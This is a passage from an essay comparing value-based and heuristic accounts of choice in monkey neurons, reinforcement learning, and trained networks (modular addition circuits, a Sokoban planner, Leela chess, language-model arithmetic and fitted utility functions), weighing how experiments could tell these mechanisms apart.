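Hayden and Niv point out that many of the signals depend on which options are being compared. In an early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, and strongly to B when the alternative was a worse reward, C. If the neurons represented B's value on a common scale, they should have responded the same way both times. Defenders can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the offers available, and some studies did find more stable responses. Hayden and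 Niv think it is simpler to say that the neurons encode a preference between the options on offer, which would make the signal an output of the comparison rather than an input to it.

Neurons that identify the item might also seem to track its value, because experiments often use only three or four rewards. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices with three different strengths, in an order unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders, one rises with the juices' value and one falls, so about a third of the neurons would appear to track value by chance. Hayden and Niv note that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex become more active as value rises and others less active, but most show no relation to value.

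In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis recorded many of these neurons at once while monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer program could identify the amount on offer from the activity better than chance. But it might have distinguished four different outcomes without any information about how much better one was than another.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. An experimenter could show a monkey a new combination of two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice, and check whether the neurons respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2. There would be no reason to expect the same response from a neuron that only recognised familiar outcomes. The test doesn't assume that twice as much juice is twice as good, because the total is 0.2 in both cases. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried it.

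Even with perfect recordings, researchers could distinguish a neuron that encodes value from one that encodes preference only in cases where the two differ. They have to estimate what a reward is worth to a monkey from its choices, so anything that affects those choices, such as attention, will correlate with their estimate. Some experiments change people's preferences, for example by drawing attention to an item without altering it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes too. Hayden and Niv count this as evidence against the value interpretation. A defender could say that the item has become more valuable to the person, and it is hard to see what would settle that disagreement.

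Honeybees show how a signal can correlate with value even though nothing has calculated that value. A swarm sends out scouts to inspect possible nest sites, which differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, then returns and signals how good the site seemed. The sites compete for supporters, and growing support attracts more support until the swarm decides. A researcher who recorded the signals would find that they correlated with site quality, though no bee had assessed any site as a whole.

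Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn directly what to do. In one type of reinforcement learning program, the actor–critic, a part called the actor stores only a tendency to take each action. Whenever an action turns out better than expected, the tendency to take it grows. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor reliably takes one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from these numbers that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

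In 2015, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported choices that look as if such a system made them. People learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. Suppose the worse option of the first pair won a dollar a quarter of the time, and the better option of the second pair lost a dollar a quarter of the time. The first is then worth 25 cents and the second minus 25 cents. When people had to choose between options like these, they tended to take the one that lost money. This makes sense if they had learned "take this one" and "avoid that one" within each pair. If they had stored what each option was worth on a common scale, they would have tended to take the one that won money.

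The experiment counts against values stored on a fixed common scale, but perhaps not against all stored values. If people rated each option relative to the others they had seen it with, they could have rated the better of two losing options above the worse of two winning ones. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that models with adjustable scales like this can explain some similar context effects.

Hayden and Niv's own example relies on value more than their paper's title suggests. The actor needs a critic to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation. The critic can do this for juice, money and effort together only if something has already put them on a common scale. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes such a scale, though the numbers needn't be as consistent as economists require. So the brain could lack a value for each option when it chooses and still depend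 on something like a reward function when it learns.

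## Different algorithms behind the same outputs in trained networks

Researchers can record only a fraction of a brain's neurons, so disputes about its mechanism are hard to settle. But they can read every number inside a trained neural network, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. This makes networks a good place to look for real systems that, like the three voles, behave the same way but use different mechanisms.

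### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it on a clock with 59 hours. They reported that all the networks got the sums right, but some used one algorithm and others used a different one.

Both algorithms first place each number at a point on a circle. The clock algorithm then adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, which add up to 120°, the position of 4. A network has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

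The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, which is exactly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock face, and every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes averages and absolute values, but no multiplication.

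The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. A network can get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

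Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, unless the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. But the pizza score also depends on how far apart the numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, the pizza algorithm gives the correct answer to 1 + 3 a score of 0.87 and the correct answer to 12 + 4 a score of 0.5, while the clock algorithm gives both a score of 1.

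Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They compared a network with ordinary attention (a component that lets a network adjust how strongly each input counts) to one with attention held fixed. They measured how independent the scores were of the distance between the numbers, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (complete independence). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

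In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks trained on modular addition switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention was gradually changed from fixed to ordinary. Only 34% of the paper's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, so other algorithms must exist too.

An observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, but one who saw the scores could. Whether two systems behave identically therefore depends on how much of their output we count as behaviour. The voles discussed earlier are a similar case, since their occasional mistakes revealed how much they minded capture.

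### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 with several authors in common argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are not really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

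This trick doesn't work exactly on a clock with 59 hours, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together when we go round the clock in steps of a certain size. The correct answer is in the group of every neuron that responds, and with enough different step sizes it stands out from every other number. They prove that the number of step sizes needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. In plain networks without attention, they replaced the neurons with simple wave formulas, and the networks still got every sum right.

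They accept that clock and pizza circuits can carry out this strategy in very different ways. Similarly, a program that explores a maze level by level follows the same abstract method whichever data structure it uses to store the places it still has to visit.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the clock algorithm occurs naturally at all. They took one pizza network and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these signals lay in two dimensions, and the points formed a disc. Adding two positions on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does, produces the same disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern with either kind of attention.

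This part of the dispute is about what the networks contain, and more measurements could settle it. The new evidence for a shared first step in the computation is strong. But the two original networks still differed in how much their final scores depended on distance, which a shared first step doesn't seem to explain.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a design that keeps its two inputs side by side instead of adding them. Its signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the two shapes in one family because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc, but someone else could reasonably call them different representations.

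Two networks will rarely match neuron by neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons to add hours on a 23-hour clock and found that each neuron specialised in one of 11 wave frequencies. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the neuron's random starting weights determine which one wins.

| Level of description | Are the clock and pizza networks the same? |
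|---|---|
| What they compute | Yes, both add correctly |
| Overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How they combine two points on a circle | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Which neuron carries which frequency | Almost certainly not |

The claim that values and heuristics are the same kind of thing in an agent's implementation therefore also has to specify a level of description. It is trivially true at the level of neurons, since both consist of neurons, but it becomes interesting at Marr's algorithmic level, where we can ask, for example, whether an influence combines with others before the agent plans or only afterwards.

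### Several explanations of one network

Even when researchers can inspect the whole network and agree on the level at which to explain it, they may find more than one explanation that passes their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

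The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit, meaning any part of the network that might do the job by itself. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms. For each one, they changed an intermediate step, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

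The three voles' behaviour fitted several mechanisms because the naturalist couldn't look inside the animals. The researchers could look inside the network, but more than one mechanism still fitted. The network might really compute the answer in several ways at once, or the tests might be too easy to pass.

Three papers from 2026 extended the question to language models, with mixed results. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed and found circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* found alternative circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It also found that two ways of disabling neurons,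 setting their activity to zero and substituting other activity, gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Unlike modular addition, the puzzle game Sokoban requires looking ahead. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes. The network was model-free, so it had no built-in way to predict the consequences of its actions. It solved hard levels and did better with extra time before its first move, but a large collection of rules might have produced the same behaviour.

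Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for each of these three steps inside the network.

The network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to use a square's numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. So the network's activity contained information about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't extract from the board itself.

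When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first marked out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

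They then altered the agent's plans in levels built with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added numbers that stood for "never" to the network's activity on squares along the short route, and numbers that stood for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random numbers of similar size.

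| Layer altered | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random numbers | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the marked routes influence what the agent does. A simple rule against stepping on squares marked "never" would explain why the agent avoids the short route, but not why the rest of the decoded plan also changed in the examples Bush and colleagues show. The agent also began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when the plans appeared. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples.

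In shard theory, a baby's reflex to reach for juice gradually grows into something that favours plans. The Sokoban agent shows that trial and error can produce planning in a system that wasn't built to plan, but not that this happens in brains or that the planning grew out of reflexes. The result also means that "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a system, not what the system has learned to do.

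### Look-ahead and rules of thumb in chess

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), found signs of look-ahead in the chess program Leela's neural network, which can choose a move without a separate search. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, then replaced parts of the network's activity and measured the effect on its choice. Replacing activity at squares where pieces would land in later moves had an unusually large effect. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compared alternatives, and they didn't know how it combined look-ahead with simpler heuristics.

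Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the Leela chess network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, roughly general expectations about good moves, can override the look-ahead. If so, someone who saw Leela miss a winning combination might wrongly conclude that it hadn't looked ahead.

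These findings also cast doubt on the earlier example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without a separate search but may look ahead internally, as Leela's network does.

### Arithmetic by many rules

Language models can do arithmetic, though nobody programs them with a method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". The paper classified individual neurons by the answers they promote. One neuron, for example, raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005" most, and the paper assigned it two heuristics, one for results with a certain pattern of digits and one for results from 4 to 6.

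As a made-up example, suppose a network combines such rules to answer 47 + 25. One rule might favour results between 65 and 80 because the inputs are roughly 50 and 25. Another might favour results that end in 2 because the inputs end in 7 and 5. Neither rule computes the sum alone, but 72 is the only number that satisfies both.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a newer result by Feucht and colleagues, who found a more general mechanism in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums as for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism works in base ten even though there are twelve months, so the model in effect computes 8 + 6 = 14 before answering February.

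These two results conflict less than they seem to. Each neuron in the modular addition networks also contributes only a crude signal, but He and colleagues show that the errors cancel when many neurons' signals are combined, so the whole network reliably finds the correct sum. One could fairly call such a network a bag of heuristics when looking at single neurons and an algorithm when looking at all of them together.

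In practice, the two descriptions differ over how the model will handle new cases. If the rules cover only some ranges and endings, the model should fail on sums that fall between them. If the parts form a general method, it should also succeed on kinds of question it hasn't practised, as long as it applies that method to them. Llama reuses one mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, which is evidence of a general method, though only for one kind of problem in one fairly small model.

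### Utility functions fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering*, the source of the earlier question about paintings in a fire, investigates whether language models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. The researchers gave models choices across many kinds of scenario and checked whether one utility function fitted their stated preferences. It fitted more capable models better, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

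A common way to fit a utility function to a model's choices is to assume that the model is Boltzmann-rational and find the utilities that make those choices most likely. A Boltzmann-rational model errs more often when the options have similar utilities, and a parameter β sets how reliably it picks the better one. With β = 1, it should choose an option about 73% of the time over one whose utility is 1 lower.

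A utility function won't automatically fit a model's choices between fixed options well, because the model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten options make 45 pairs. If a model chose from each pair by coin toss, the chance that its choices formed a consistent ranking would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 10 million. When a utility function does fit a model's choices well, something fairly stable must be producing them.

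The improvement with capability is harder to interpret. Suppose two models rank three options the same way, but one misreads the question 20% of the time and the other 2%. The first will give circular answers in about 16% of cases and the second in about 2%. The second model looks much more coherent, although its values are the same. Some of the reported trend could come from larger models making fewer mistakes.

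Critics also object that language models' stated preferences shift with the wording of a question and the order of the options. An experimenter can partly correct for order by asking each question both ways round. Suppose a model's utility for A is 1 higher than for B, but it chooses as if coming first added 1.5 to an option's utility. It will choose A 92% of the time when A comes first and 38% of the time when A comes second, for an average of 65%. This average correctly implies that the model prefers A, but the fitted difference in utility is 0.62 instead of 1. If the model had no preference between A and B and always chose the first option, averaging would make it look indifferent and hide the rule it was following.

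Changes of wording are more serious. A model might choose one of two policies when the question gives the number of people saved, and the other when it gives the number who die. No utility function over policies fits both answers unless we describe the options so finely that some function would fit any answers.

Defenders can reply that people's answers are unstable too. Seeing a random number changed how much students would pay for wine, but they still ranked the goods sensibly. Some answers can therefore be unstable even when a core of preferences is stable. To find that core, researchers would need to vary the wording and order of the questions and see which preferences stay the same. A utility function fitted to a single form of question can't separate the stable preferences from the effects of that form.

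Even preferences that stay the same under every rewording could come from a list of priorities or a memorised ranking instead of computed utilities, and we can't tell which from a good fit. The Sokoban experiment suggests a test. Researchers could train a probe to read an option's fitted utility from the model's activity, then alter that activity to raise the utility of one painting. If the model then chose to save that painting in open-ended answers, and gave up more for it in trades that weren't used to train the probe, the utility would seem to help produce the model's choices. If only the answers to the original questions changed, the number might just record a choice the model had already made in some other way.
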